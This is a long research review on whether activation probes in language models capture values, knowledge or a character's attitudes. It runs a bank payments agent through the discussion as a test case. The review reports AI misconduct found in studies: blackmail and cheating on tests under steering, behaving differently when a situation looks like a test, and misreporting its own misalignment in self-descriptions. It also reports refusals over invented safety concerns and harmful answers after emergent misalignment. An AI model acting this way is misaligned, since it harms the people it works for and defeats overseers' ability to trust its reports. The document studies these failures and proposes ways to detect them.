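Gilg and colleagues asked whether each character has its own representation of what it prefers or whether characters share one. They fitted each task's utility μ to the model's choices so that

P(the model chooses A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ converts the difference into a probability using the bell curve. Two tasks with equal utilities each have a 50 per cent chance, and a task that is ahead by 1 has an 84 per cent chance. The probe's predictions for held-out tasks, which had a correlation of 0.867 with the utilities on Gemma, reached 0.943 on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B.

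High correlations like these do not show that a probe has found a preference. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project, uses mathematics to illustrate the problem. If a model likes mathematics, a probe can predict its choices by detecting that a task is a maths problem, without detecting any evaluation of the task. The two kinds of probe can be distinguished when the context changes the model's preferences. A probe that detects only mathematics will give the same scores as before, but the scores of one that detects an evaluation should change with the preferences.

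Gilg and colleagues count a representation as evaluative only if it predicts what the model prefers across tasks and contexts, its response to a task changes when the model's evaluation of that task changes, and steering along it changes what the model chooses.

They tested for changes in evaluation by altering the prompt and keeping the task the same. When they told a model that it adored or hated cheese, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese rose and fell with the model's choices, with a correlation of about 0.95. The probe could have been responding only to the word "cheese" in both the prompt and the task. A harder version controlled for this by giving the model a ten-sentence biography in which one sentence described either a fascination with a subject or a distaste for it. Both biographies mention the subject, so the mention alone cannot explain a difference between them. The probe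 ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 such comparisons on Gemma.

The evil persona is a harder test because it reverses a preference that developers work hard to instil in post-training. Under this persona, Gemma's probe scored harmful tasks above benign ones, while the comparison probe, which used a text encoder, did not. But the comparison probe's harmful-minus-benign score still rose from −3.23 to −1.01, about two-thirds of the way to zero, so the wording of the conversation probably accounts for part of the shift. Only the change of sign distinguishes Gemma's probe, and it appeared only when the researchers read the probe at the end of a prewritten response. When they read it at the end of the user's request, or used Qwen, the gap narrowed without reversing. The gap also narrowed without reversing under a persona called Aura, which claims to have an inner life but does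 not prefer harm, so a persona prompt alone does not cause the reversal.

Next, the researchers measured the choices of six other characters and tried to predict them with the probe they had fitted on the Assistant. The evil character's utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.146, so a probe that tracked only the Assistant's preferences would predict the evil character's choices slightly worse than chance. The probe's actual correlation was +0.243, which suggests that the two characters share some of the representation. The overlap seems small, since a correlation of 0.243 corresponds to about 6 per cent of the variance. In the earlier report, the Assistant's probe reached only −0.16 for the same character, although a probe fitted on a different villain reached 0.68.

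The researchers took pairs of characters other than the Assistant, fitted a probe on one and applied it while the other was speaking. On average, the probe's scores correlated at 0.43 with the preferences of the character who was speaking and at 0.67 with those of the character the probe was fitted on. The scores of a probe fitted on the Assistant are therefore likely to still reflect some of the Assistant's opinions when the pickpocket is speaking. A researcher who saw "wrong" persist might conclude that the model has a stable value, when the persistence came from the probe. Fitting on more characters reduces the problem. With 2,000 tasks in total, the average correlation for characters left out of the fitting rose from 0.49 with one source character to 0.71 with four.

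Gilg and colleagues also looked for a fixed, Assistant-like preference underneath all the characters. After they accounted for the tastes of the two characters in each pair, the remainder of the scores resembled the Assistant's tastes no more than the mathematician's. This is evidence against the idea that the Assistant underlies every character. We can learn little from it about a shoggoth, whose aims need not resemble those of any character in the study or affect a choice between a poem and a maths problem.

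### Whether the direction only measures obedience

Steering along the direction let the researchers almost completely control which of two tasks Gemma chose, even when only one was harmful. But the direction might represent doing what the persona prompt says rather than liking a task. The evil persona's prompt tells the model to enjoy cruelty, so a state that tracked obedience would also favour harmful tasks under that prompt.

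The researchers' best reply is that steering can make a persona go against its prompt. If steering only strengthened obedience, it would always push the evil persona towards the harmful task, but the persona chose whichever task the steering favoured. Steering also still changed the choice from about 10 to about 90 per cent when the researchers moved the persona prompt to an earlier message, followed by the reply "Understood." They could predict the preferences of eleven characters that other researchers had trained into Llama-3.1-8B, where there is no persona prompt to obey. Another prompt expressed love for mathematics and boredom with cheese, but did not specify how to resolve a conflict between them. The scores for a maths problem about cheese followed the way the model resolved it.

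Their experiments with open-ended questions fit the objection better. When asked what makes a meaningful life, the model with the evil prompt at first refused to play the role and recommended empathy. After the researchers added the direction, it praised betrayal and screaming. Its evilness ratings on such questions rose from 3.14 to 4.9, while the Assistant's stayed at the bottom of the scale. It looks rather as if the model had begun to follow its persona prompt. The researchers answer that steering also changes the Assistant, which has no persona prompt, and that the changes don't look like obedience at either extreme. Steering one way made it refuse harmless requests because of invented safety concerns, and steering the other way made it turn down work as beneath it.

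The replies make simple obedience an unlikely explanation. Gilg and colleagues accept that they do not rule out every explanation involving instructions, or that steering makes one task more prominent in the model's processing. Williams points out two weaknesses that add to the doubt, the ablation result on Gemma and the failure to steer Qwen. Removing the direction changed fewer of Gemma's choices than removing a random direction did, so the direction can control a choice that the model normally makes by other means. After the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist, instead of just prompting it, the Assistant's probe scored −0.10 at predicting the sadist's preferences, so further training can apparently make an existing probe useless.

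### Liking a task and objecting to theft

A preference between tasks need not reflect a moral value. The mathematician persona's least-liked tasks included writing a story about a dog and a cat who become best friends, presumably not for moral reasons. The direction also depends very little on harmful tasks. When the researchers left out the data set of harmful requests, about a tenth of the total, the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. Leaving out a larger set of everyday instructions reduced the similarity to 0.71.

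The direction seems to represent something broader than taste in tasks. True statements score higher than false ones, and on Gemma a true statement would outscore a false one about nine times in ten. Steering with the direction also affects whether the model gives ethical warnings. In one scenario, a finance chief wants help with an email that tips off a friend about a secret acquisition. Adding the direction to the words about the tip-off suppressed the warning that the model would otherwise give. In harmless versions of such scenarios, the model raised imaginary ethical problems in 49 per cent of trials when the researchers subtracted the direction from the corresponding words, compared with 2 per cent when they steered on a neutral passage elsewhere in the prompt.

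So a general sense of "good" or "bad" affects both what Gemma chooses and what it warns about, much as the evaluation heads that Liga and colleagues studied responded both to children being mocked and to raffles being lost. A value against theft would have to be more specific. It should make the agent avoid taking the deposit because that is stealing, even when it would otherwise choose the task. Steering towards "good" does not protect such a value, and it raised the Assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 per cent.

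### Emotions that belong to whoever is speaking

If characters share machinery for preferences, they may share it for other attitudes too. Williams describes a 2026 study by Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic that examined this for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. From stories in which a character feels a particular emotion, they computed a direction for each of 171 emotions by subtracting average activations, much as Yu and colleagues did for care. These directions were also active in ordinary conversations where nobody had asked about feelings.

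The researchers then asked whether the Assistant's emotions have directions of their own. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other party's, and both sets stayed the same whoever filled the two roles. The model uses the same representation when the Assistant is about to give a frightened reply as when it predicts one from the user or processes a dialogue between two strangers in a story. The researchers report no significant representations specific to the Assistant or to humans. When a user asked the Assistant to play a sad character, the model used the same directions as for the Assistant's own expressions of sadness.

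That is close to the single mechanism we would expect in a system that has to write for everybody. Post-training seems to have changed the mechanism's settings more than the mechanism itself. It strengthened reflective and brooding states and weakened playful and spiteful ones, in a similar pattern across calm and dangerous scenarios, as if the developers had adjusted one character's temperament.

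These shared directions also affect behaviour. Steering Claude towards desperation made it more likely to blackmail someone who stood in its way and to cheat on the tests that scored its work. A representation can therefore influence serious conduct without being the system's own in any special sense. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions". Williams questions this term because the directions might be closer to beliefs about a speaker's feelings. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that the directions alter output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals. Neither criticism disputes that the representations are shared.

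### Probes read only while the Assistant speaks

Most researchers who fit a moral probe read it only under the default Assistant persona. If the probe's direction represents "the current speaker disapproves", adding more scenarios in the Assistant's turn will not reveal this, because the Assistant is the speaker in all of them.

The remedy is to keep Dana's sentence fixed and change who is speaking and where the probe reads. On the user's turn, the direction might carry the user's attitude. If the score falls when a proud pickpocket tells the story, that is evidence against the knowledge reading. If it stays the same, the researcher has to check whether the probe only tracks the opinions of the character it was trained on. A further problem is that directions for properties such as factuality can change within a single conversation to suit the model's role, as Andrew Lampinen and colleagues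 found in work cited by Gilg and colleagues.

It also matters whether the character is an assigned persona or a character in a story. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, compared a model's internal features when it answered as the Assistant, played an assigned persona and narrated a story character. The assigned personas kept a core of features associated with the Assistant, though they differed from the Assistant increasingly in later layers. Story characters lacked that core. A model told to be a pickpocket may therefore still be partly the Assistant, so if it still judges theft "wrong", that is weaker evidence of its own values than the same judgment made while narrating a pickpocket's memoirs. They also found that the Assistant can drift into the more immersive mode typical of role-play and stories without any instruction, so a researcher can't assume that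 the default persona is a fixed baseline.

If the score does follow the character, it could be the character's own evaluation or the model's description of him, such as "this man sees nothing wrong with picking pockets". Steering doesn't easily separate the two, because an author who changes her mind about what a character wants will also write different actions for him. Williams distinguishes playing a persona, where its attitudes are fictional, from realising one, where the attitudes are real and belong to the persona. He leans towards the first because a small set of features seems to control which persona is active, as if someone were keeping in mind the aim of playing a part, while human personality does not appear to depend on one such representation. He says this is far from conclusive.

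### Whether a stable character is enough

The distinction may not matter for many purposes. If the Assistant never takes clients' money, the result for the bank is the same whether the Assistant's honesty is real or fictional. The same is true of bad behaviour. Murray Shanahan and colleagues, whom Williams quotes, observed that a chatbot role-playing an instinct for survival could do at least as much harm as a person who really feels threatened.

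Williams replies that the hypotheses make different predictions about when a system will become dangerous and what would prevent it. If the payments agent's honesty belongs to a character, the danger comes from anything that changes the character, such as a long emotional conversation or an instruction to be ruthless, and the bank could monitor the agent's position on something like the Assistant Axis. If another agent is performing the character, that agent becomes dangerous when an opportunity makes the performance no longer worthwhile, and the monitor might detect no departure from the Assistant character until the money was gone.

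*Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?*, a post on an online forum, argues that the difference between human care and a chatbot's will show in unfamiliar situations. It compares a man whose parent is gravely ill with an actor who has spent a week learning to imitate his grief. Nobody can tell the two apart until a doctor offers a cure for a hundred thousand dollars. The son pays at once, and the actor refuses because he has no connection with the patient. According to the post, human care comes from kinship and from a brain that partly reproduces other people's feelings, whereas a chatbot learns to write what a caring person would write. Humans and chatbots should therefore act differently when given much more power and many more options. They might also differ over help that the recipient could never recognise as help, since someone who only wants to appear caring gains nothing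 from giving it.

The analogy depends on the actor having a life and interests apart from his role. On the operating system view, there is no such actor behind the character, and one commenter made roughly this objection. A base model writing as an internet troll has no polite self underneath, and no private aims to return to when the role conflicts with them. The commenter added that personality traits are useful for describing people because they carry over to new situations, and that models have learned them that way. If a model can work out what a kind person would do in an unusual case, it is not obvious why it should stop doing so in a very unusual one.

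The reply answers the worry about an actor behind the Assistant, but the Assistant's behaviour could change even without one. A character can be stable in every situation that people have tested and still have no settled response to a new one. In a situation that no text describes, the model has to extrapolate, and its training data about powerful AI systems consists largely of stories in which they misuse their power. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data.

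The forum's readers also disagreed about whether anyone could find out. The author called some of the relevant situations untestable, since nobody can offer a model real control of the world. A commenter replied that it would be a surprising coincidence if a caring character held up perfectly until exactly when the system became able to take over. Some divergence should appear earlier, the commenter argued, perhaps among agents with a lot of freedom in an elaborate video game. The author agreed that this was probable, but pointed out that models increasingly recognise tests, and that a tempting opportunity to misuse power tends to look like a test.

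The commenter seems to be right that smaller tests are worth running, since a bank does not need to know what its agent would do if it controlled the world. The bank could let the agent find an error that will cost a client money. Correcting the error would make the agent miss its own target, and neither the client nor the bank would ever learn who had corrected it. An agent that only performs concern for an audience has no reason to correct the error if it believes it has no audience.

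## Comparing moral judgments with conduct

The bank can learn more from such a trial if a researcher first asks the model whether an act is wrong, then gives it a task in which the same act is available and useful but nobody has described it as a moral question. If the model says the act is wrong and then performs it, its moral knowledge did not control its conduct on that occasion. If it says the act is wrong and holds back, that is some evidence that it holds the value, though it might have held back for another reason.

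### Matching the question to the task

Suppose a researcher asks a payments agent "Is it wrong to steal from a client?" and the agent says yes. The researcher then gives it forty pages of ledgers that list the client's deposit as "unallocated, ref. 4471". If the agent uses the money, it may have ignored its own judgment, or it may not have noticed whose money it was. Comparing its answer with its conduct can't distinguish these explanations, because the theft is explicit in the question but not in the ledgers.

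It is better to write the task first and base the question on it. The researcher copies everything the agent would have read by the moment of decision, including its instructions and persona, into a separate conversation. The researcher then adds "Would it be wrong to make this transfer?" at the end. The agent gets the same material without the question. The conversations should be separate because a model that has just condemned the transfer might avoid it to stay consistent. Asking the question and then having the agent act in the same conversation is still useful as an extra condition. If the agent makes the transfer less often in that condition, it had the relevant knowledge but did not use it until asked.

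The format of the answer can also create a gap between judgment and conduct. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, describes work by the philosopher Joshua May and others, who cite a case in which models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they chose from a list or answered briefly in their own words. A researcher can allow for this by asking another copy of the model what it would do, in the same format as the verdict. A model that says it would leave the deposit alone and then takes it has a different problem from one that calls the transfer wrong but says it would make it anyway.

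The task also needs a version in which the act is innocent. The agent always has a shortfall to cover, and the versions differ only in one line of an email, where the client either has or has not agreed to let the bank use the deposit. The table gives invented figures for 100 runs in each condition.

| | Model calls the transfer wrong | Agent makes the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Client has not agreed | 98 | 30 |
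| Client has agreed | 3 | 90 |

In 30 runs the agent makes the transfer without the client's consent, which the model nearly always condemns. When the client has agreed, the agent makes the transfer in 90 runs, so it knows how to and has a use for the money. Removing consent therefore lowers the transfer rate by 60 points and changes the model's verdicts by 95 points. If the agent had made the transfer 30 times in both versions, the gap in the first row would be the same, but its restraint would have had nothing to do with theft.

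Few existing tests are this demanding. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises tests that highlight the morally relevant features for the model. An agent working through invoices, by contrast, has to notice for itself that a client never agreed to something. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) finds that evaluations rely heavily on curated scenarios and on whether the model's verdicts are accurate.

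### Stated values and chosen actions

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that models report with the actions they choose. The researchers collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit about work, money, education, relationships and everyday ethics. For each request, two language models wrote actions expressing the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The researchers arranged these actions into 15,000 questions with four options, each expressing a different value. Ten models answered the questions and completed a standard questionnaire that asks respondents how closely they resemble people described in short portraits. The researchers recruited 55 Americans to do the same with about 110 scenarios each, and kept the 47 who passed the attention checks.

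Each model or person then had two profiles of ten numbers, one from the questionnaire and one from the choices. The two profiles correlated at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Huang and colleagues call this a "knowledge-action gap".

The title is stronger than the design supports, because choosing an option in a stranger's dilemma is still answering a question. The two halves are also poorly matched, since one uses general portraits and the other uses particular situations. A respondent could value security highly and still find the secure option foolish in most of those situations. The correlation of 0.32 is also very uncertain. If we treat the ten values as a random sample, it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. Averaging over ten models hardly reduces this uncertainty, because their profiles of choices correlated with one another at 0.99 or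 above.

Huang and colleagues attribute that agreement to alignment training. But the models' choices also correlated at 0.99 with those of the average person, although individual people differed widely. Perhaps options expressing some values were better advice, and averaging over many questions reveals this.

The same researchers told four models to pick the option that best expressed a given value, and the models succeeded 88.7 per cent of the time. When told to answer as somebody who strongly holds the value, they did slightly worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, 3.9 points on average. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a gap between knowing what a value implies and being willing to act on it. But people who prize achievement don't always choose the most ambitious option, so a lower score might instead mean that a model portrayed such a person more realistically.

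Averaging a model's moral judgments can hide inconsistencies among them. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two violations was morally worse, using seven moral principles, and checked whether the choices fitted any ranking. For example, someone who thinks cruelty worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than disrespect, should think cruelty worse than disrespect. A single ranking fitted 36 of 60 sets of choices under a lenient test, which required the model to follow the ranking at least half the time on each pair. Reversing the order of the two violations changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet when the researchers averaged all the results, four of the five models had neat and nearly identical rankings, which matched none of the individual sets.

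The figure of 26 out of 30 is a harsh measure, because one swap anywhere among seven principles counts as a change and the models answered without reasoning first. Still, if a model's verdict changes when the order of the options changes, it has no settled verdict to compare its conduct with.

In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried three methods of measuring a model's values and found that the results of each were only weakly related to the model's action preferences. Two methods used the probabilities the model gave to different answers, and the third used the text it wrote. Despite the word "probing", none of them fitted classifiers to the model's activations. All three gave quite different results when the prompt or the answer options changed in ways that did not affect their meaning.

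Unreliable measurement would weaken the correlation even if values strongly influenced actions. In the standard formula,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, a true correlation of 0.7 would appear as about 0.41. A weak correlation may therefore mean that models do not act on their values, or that the researchers have not measured the values well. In either case, these measurements are not a sound basis for predicting what an agent will do.

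### Separating a value from what comes with it

Good conduct usually has pleasant side effects, and a model may have learned to pursue the side effects instead of the conduct. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to distinguish the two. Suppose you repeatedly choose doctors who take time to explain the options, and they all happen to be family doctors. An assistant could infer from this that you want explanations or that you want family doctors. Making it choose between a family doctor who explains little and a specialist who explains a lot shows which inference it made.

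The benchmark does this with descriptions of AI tools. In one legal example, a user keeps choosing a tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its user over one that corrects past errors and never changes its methods. The test question swaps the styles, so the tool that avoids harming people is now the one that never changes its methods. Across 12,000 questions, the researchers gave nine models 5, 20 or 40 such examples in the prompt and asked which tool the user would choose next. On average, the models followed the value in 30 per cent of cases and the style in the rest. Every model followed the value less than 50 per cent of the time, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Explicitly telling the models to generalise from the value helped somewhat, but the rates stayed below chance.

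These models predicted another person's choice from examples in a prompt, so the result concerns their knowledge of that person's values. The style answer isn't strictly an error, since the examples support both interpretations equally. The same design would also work for testing conduct, because post-training has the same ambiguity whenever the honest answer is also the one that pleases the user. A researcher could train an agent only on cases where correct accounts satisfy the client, then test it on an account where the correct entry will infuriate the client.

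### Agents that respond to the wording

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested agents in simulated jobs. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial plant detects a chemical leak. It has been told to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that it must act now. The researchers wrote five paraphrases that kept every morally relevant fact, and combined each with five levels of harm, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a school. They ran each combination 100 times on each of nine leading models. They call the agent's choice a "verdict", but this report classes it as conduct.

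Some variation between paraphrases is due to chance, so the researchers subtract it:

variance due to wording = s² − p(1 − p)/n

Here s² is the variance of the five rates, p is their average and n is the number of runs for each. If an agent intervenes in 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of runs under the five paraphrases, s² is 0.1, and chance accounts for only 0.0025 of that. Subtracting this leaves a standard deviation of about 31 percentage points, all due to wording.

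In the most extreme case, paraphrasing alone changed a model's rate by 99 points. None of the nine models behaved coherently in all three jobs, and success in one did not predict success in another. Libert and colleagues suggest that such agents are not currently the kind of thing that can be aligned. That seems too strong, because they deliberately chose dilemmas with two defensible options, where a small change in wording might sway anyone. But the result is a serious problem for comparing verdicts with conduct, since the 68-point gap in the first row of the table above could come entirely from one unlucky phrasing of the task. Researchers need several phrasings of both the task and the question.

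A 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, which tested whether agents would resort to blackmail, has the same difficulty. Libert and colleagues cite its finding that calling the agent "the AI system" instead of giving it a name affected blackmail more than removing the explicit goal conflict did. The name has no bearing on whether blackmail is wrong, though it may well affect which character the model plays. Anyone who repeats the study should vary both the name and the goals before concluding that an agent blackmailed someone to protect its goals.

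### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Researchers can also change a model's conduct and check whether its moral knowledge changes too. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines this as an increase in misbehaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the subject of the training, and that is not just a loss of ability. The paper warns that researchers often measure it with about fifty questions or fewer, so the reported rates depend heavily on the questions chosen.

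Emergent misalignment works as a natural experiment because training on insecure code teaches a model nothing about what people condemn. If the model's conduct gets much worse but its scores on a moral probe stay the same, the state the probe measures was not enough to produce good conduct. If the scores change along with the conduct, that state is more likely to belong to a character the model plays or to guide what the model does.

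A rival explanation is that fine-tuning only wears away the effects of post-training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a misaligned model and its base model gave similarly high probabilities to a harmful answer that the assistant version suppressed. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) emphasises that most of the broad misalignment disappeared when Betley's team presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. If fine-tuning only wore away post-training, it should have done so in both cases. The apparent intent behind the code seems to matter, which fits the explanation that training selects a more malicious persona.

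No study has come to light that applied the same moral probe to a model's internal representations before and after training on antisocial material. The nearest evidence comes from models' answers. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) gave models moral dilemmas before and after narrow fine-tuning on such material. In dilemmas where both duty and consequences count against the harmful act, endorsement of harm rose from 22.3 to 44.3 per cent. The models' stated judgments therefore got worse too, which doesn't fit the simple picture of a system that judges as before but no longer acts on its judgments. However, the fine-tuned models may have been answering in the role of a villain, and could still represent what people condemn. To test this, the researchers would also have to ask the models what most people would say.

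*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports a related gap in ordinary assistants. When they accept a harmful request, they often still represent it internally as harmful.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, used probes before and after fine-tuning, though for truth rather than morality. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on false but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 per cent to over 60 per cent as the training answers became more wrong. The trained models gave false answers to open-ended questions but still preferred the true ones in multiple-choice questions. But the more wrong the training answers had been, the less a truth probe separated them from true ones.

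The researchers then taught the model false versions of 12 facts from the news, one at a time. The more a probe still favoured the true fact afterwards, the more misaligned the model was, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that models become misaligned when they assert what they don't believe. That may be so, but the probe results from their two experiments are inconsistent. The most misaligned models appear to be those whose probes separated truth from falsehood least in the first experiment and most in the second.

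A moral version of this study should therefore measure what the misaligned model knows in two ways, by applying the old probe and by fitting a new one. If the old probe fails and the new one succeeds, the moral information is still there but the model represents it differently.

### What misaligned models report about themselves

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) asked emergently misaligned models to describe themselves. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, and then on correct versions of the same material. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, using the worst of ten responses to each prompt. After the first round of fine-tuning, the trivia models averaged 0.71 and the code models 0.39. When asked how misaligned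 they were, the models gave self-ratings of 0.62 and 0.36, far above those of the original models. Across 15 models, harmfulness and self-ratings correlated at 0.79.

Training on correct answers brought the trivia models' self-assessment down to 0.14, but their harmfulness fell only to 0.43. The scales aren't strictly comparable, but someone who relied on the self-reports would have thought the models' harmfulness was nearly gone. The researchers also gave the models a questionnaire on moral foundations at each stage, which, like the self-reports, records answers rather than activations.

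Two months later, a study with an overlapping team weakened the conclusion that such models can describe themselves accurately. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of harmful material and asked each model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. Models trained on bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports chose the misaligned description in at least 96 per cent of trials. Models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always chose the aligned one, yet judged by the worst of ten responses to each question, they gave harmful answers to 65, 97 and 92 per cent of questions respectively. The insecure-code model picked out its own harmless responses 97 per cent of the time, but its own harmful ones only 14 per cent of the time.

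The same three models did rate themselves as somewhat misaligned on other scales, at 0.28 to 0.41 compared with 0.04 for the original model, so their self-descriptions depend partly on how one asks. Weckauff and colleagues point out that even an accurate self-report may not come from introspection, because a malicious character would naturally call itself malicious.

The six models also rated the harmfulness of one another's responses. All six rated harmless responses too high and harmful ones too low. Any imprecise rater's scores drift towards the middle of a scale, so these errors don't necessarily mean that the models' grasp of harm had deteriorated.

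### Why good conduct is not decisive

An agent that leaves the deposit alone in every trial may be imitating honest bookkeepers. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) call this the facsimile problem: a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. They recommend new test cases that are hard to answer by guessing, because models have been trained on most published moral tests and the commentary on them. They also recommend changing one detail at a time. For example, a competent model should judge lying to one's spouse acceptable if the lie protects a surprise party, but the day of the week should not affect its judgment.

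Moral competence in this sense is not the same as holding a value. The consultant who predicts juries could respond to every relevant consideration and remain indifferent to theft. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some people reserve the term "moral competence" for agents with motivation and concern for others, and says that current models lack it in this stronger sense. Researchers who report moral competence should say which sense they mean.

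To test whether an agent's conduct is only imitation, researchers can disguise theft and make innocent acts look like theft. In one case, the client's deposit might sit in the bank's own working account because of an old arrangement that only one email mentions. In another, the agent might find an unexplained withdrawal that the client had requested by telephone. An agent that copies familiar examples should miss some thefts and mistake some innocent acts for theft. If it correctly follows the client's consent through many arrangements that nobody has written about, it may have learned to do so by imitation, but that is no longer a reason to discount its conduct.

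An agent may also behave well because of incentives, for instance if complaints lower its score. To test for this, the researcher can make complaints impossible or set up the situation so that honesty causes them.

A model may also behave well because the situation resembles a test. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) gave models moral dilemmas that either stated a person's demographic group or left the models to infer it. Harmful decisions were 4.4 percentage points more common when the label was hidden, in otherwise identical dilemmas. The difference persisted when the models inferred the group correctly, so failure to recognise the group does not explain it. Shafiei and colleagues call this "performative compliance". Their results do not show that the models believed they were being tested, since an explicit label could also just draw attention to fairness. But on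 either explanation, a test with the label visible underestimates how often the models make harmful decisions without it.

A perfect record is also limited evidence of good conduct. If an agent takes the deposit in none of 100 independent runs, the true rate at which it takes the deposit could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, an agent with 1,000 such opportunities a year would take the money about thirty times.

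### Why a lapse is not decisive either

People do things they believe to be wrong, which philosophers call weakness of will. If someone who thinks lying is wrong lies to avoid an awkward conversation and regrets it afterwards, we do not usually conclude that he never valued honesty. The people in Huang's study also showed a gap between their stated values and their choices, although they were only choosing options on a screen.

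A lapse by a model may also be a mistake, such as misreading the ledger, losing track of an early instruction, or using the wrong tool. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, make the general point that a single failure or success does not show whether a model has a capacity. The researcher can check for mistakes by asking a copy of the agent, at the moment of decision, whose money is in account 4471. If the copy answers correctly and calls the transfer wrong, the agent probably did not misread the ledger.

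Weakness of will is harder to check for and can be used to excuse any misconduct, so the explanation should be tested by its predictions. A weak-willed agent should give in more often as the temptation grows and hold out longer when the theft is more serious. It should also be willing to guard against temptation in advance. Before any shortfall arises, the researcher could let the agent decide whether to require a human signature for every use of a client's deposit, which would slow its work. An agent that cares about clients' money but gives in under pressure has a reason to accept the requirement, while an agent that doesn't care has one only if it expects the choice to impress someone.

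The bank may reasonably refuse to employ a weak-willed agent, but what it should do next still depends on whether the agent has the value at all. If the value is present but too weak, removing the temptation or strengthening the value might be enough. An agent without the value may find another opportunity as soon as the bank closes this one.

### Patterns that would count

Each explanation is consistent with some good and some bad conduct, so the evidence has to come from how conduct changes over many cases. The table shows what each explanation, taken alone, predicts about how often the agent takes a deposit without consent.

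| Change to the task | Value against theft | Copying familiar cases | Avoiding complaints | Recognising tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The theft takes an unfamiliar form | little change | rises | little change | little change |
| Nobody can discover it or complain | little change | little change | rises | little change |
| Nothing suggests a test | little change | little change | little change | rises |

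A researcher should make the changes together as well as separately. A scenario in which nobody could ever find out what the agent did looks rather like a test, so an agent that recognises tests may behave best in the scenarios designed to reveal misconduct. If it leaves the deposit alone in an obvious test with no auditor but takes it in dull, realistic work with no auditor, test recognition is the likely explanation.

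The view that the model holds a value gains support if the agent's restraint depends on whether the client consented, across different wordings, tools and roles, and if it takes higher stakes to make the agent commit a worse theft. This view loses support if the agent's moral judgment stays the same but its conduct changes with whether an auditor is present or what an account is called. The researcher should report each scenario separately, because an agent that is always honest in one job and never in another has the same average as one that is honest half the time in both.

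Even a perfect pattern would not show that the state behind Dana's "wrong" produced it. To test this, the researcher has to ablate the state while the agent works. Suppose that ablating it raises the number of transfers without consent from 30 to 75 in 100 and leaves the number with consent at about 90, while ablating a random direction has no such effect. The state would then be responsible for much of the agent's restraint in this task, and the researcher could check whether the same happens in other roles. None of the comparisons between verdicts and conduct described above included such an ablation.

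## Assessing a claim step by step: a worked example

In this invented example, a company offers the bank a payments agent and says, "Our model values avoiding harm, because a probe detects harm with 95 per cent accuracy." Because people supplied the labels, the figure is equally consistent with all three readings. The claim may still be true, and the bank's assessor can test it.

She first needs to know what the company measured. If 95 of every 100 test sentences were harmless, a probe that always returned "harmless" would also score 95%. Suppose the company replies that half the sentences were harmful, that it read the probe at layer 20, and that the Assistant was speaking throughout. She now has a specific direction to test, and she knows nobody has tried it on another persona.

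### What each reading predicts

The table shows what each reading predicts in six tests. "Readout" means the probe's score, and a reversed persona is a character who likes what the Assistant objects to.

| Test | Knowledge reading | Character reading | Value reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out scenarios | high | high | high |
| Scenarios where common opinion and the character diverge | readout follows common opinion | readout follows the character | readout follows what the system itself avoids |
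| The same scenarios under a reversed persona | readout stays put | readout reverses | readout stays put |
| Intervening on the direction while the model gives verdicts | verdicts change | verdicts change | verdicts change |
| Intervening while the agent works and nobody mentions harm | conduct seldom changes | conduct may change, depending on the character | conduct changes in every role |
| Making harm avoidance costly to another goal | intervening does not alter the cost the agent accepts | intervening alters it for some characters | intervening alters it in every role |

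A probe's accuracy cannot be evidence for one reading over another, and it can stay the same when the model's behaviour changes. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that a probe for moral content was 100 per cent accurate at every stage of training examined, although the model's mechanism for refusing requests formed only in post-training.

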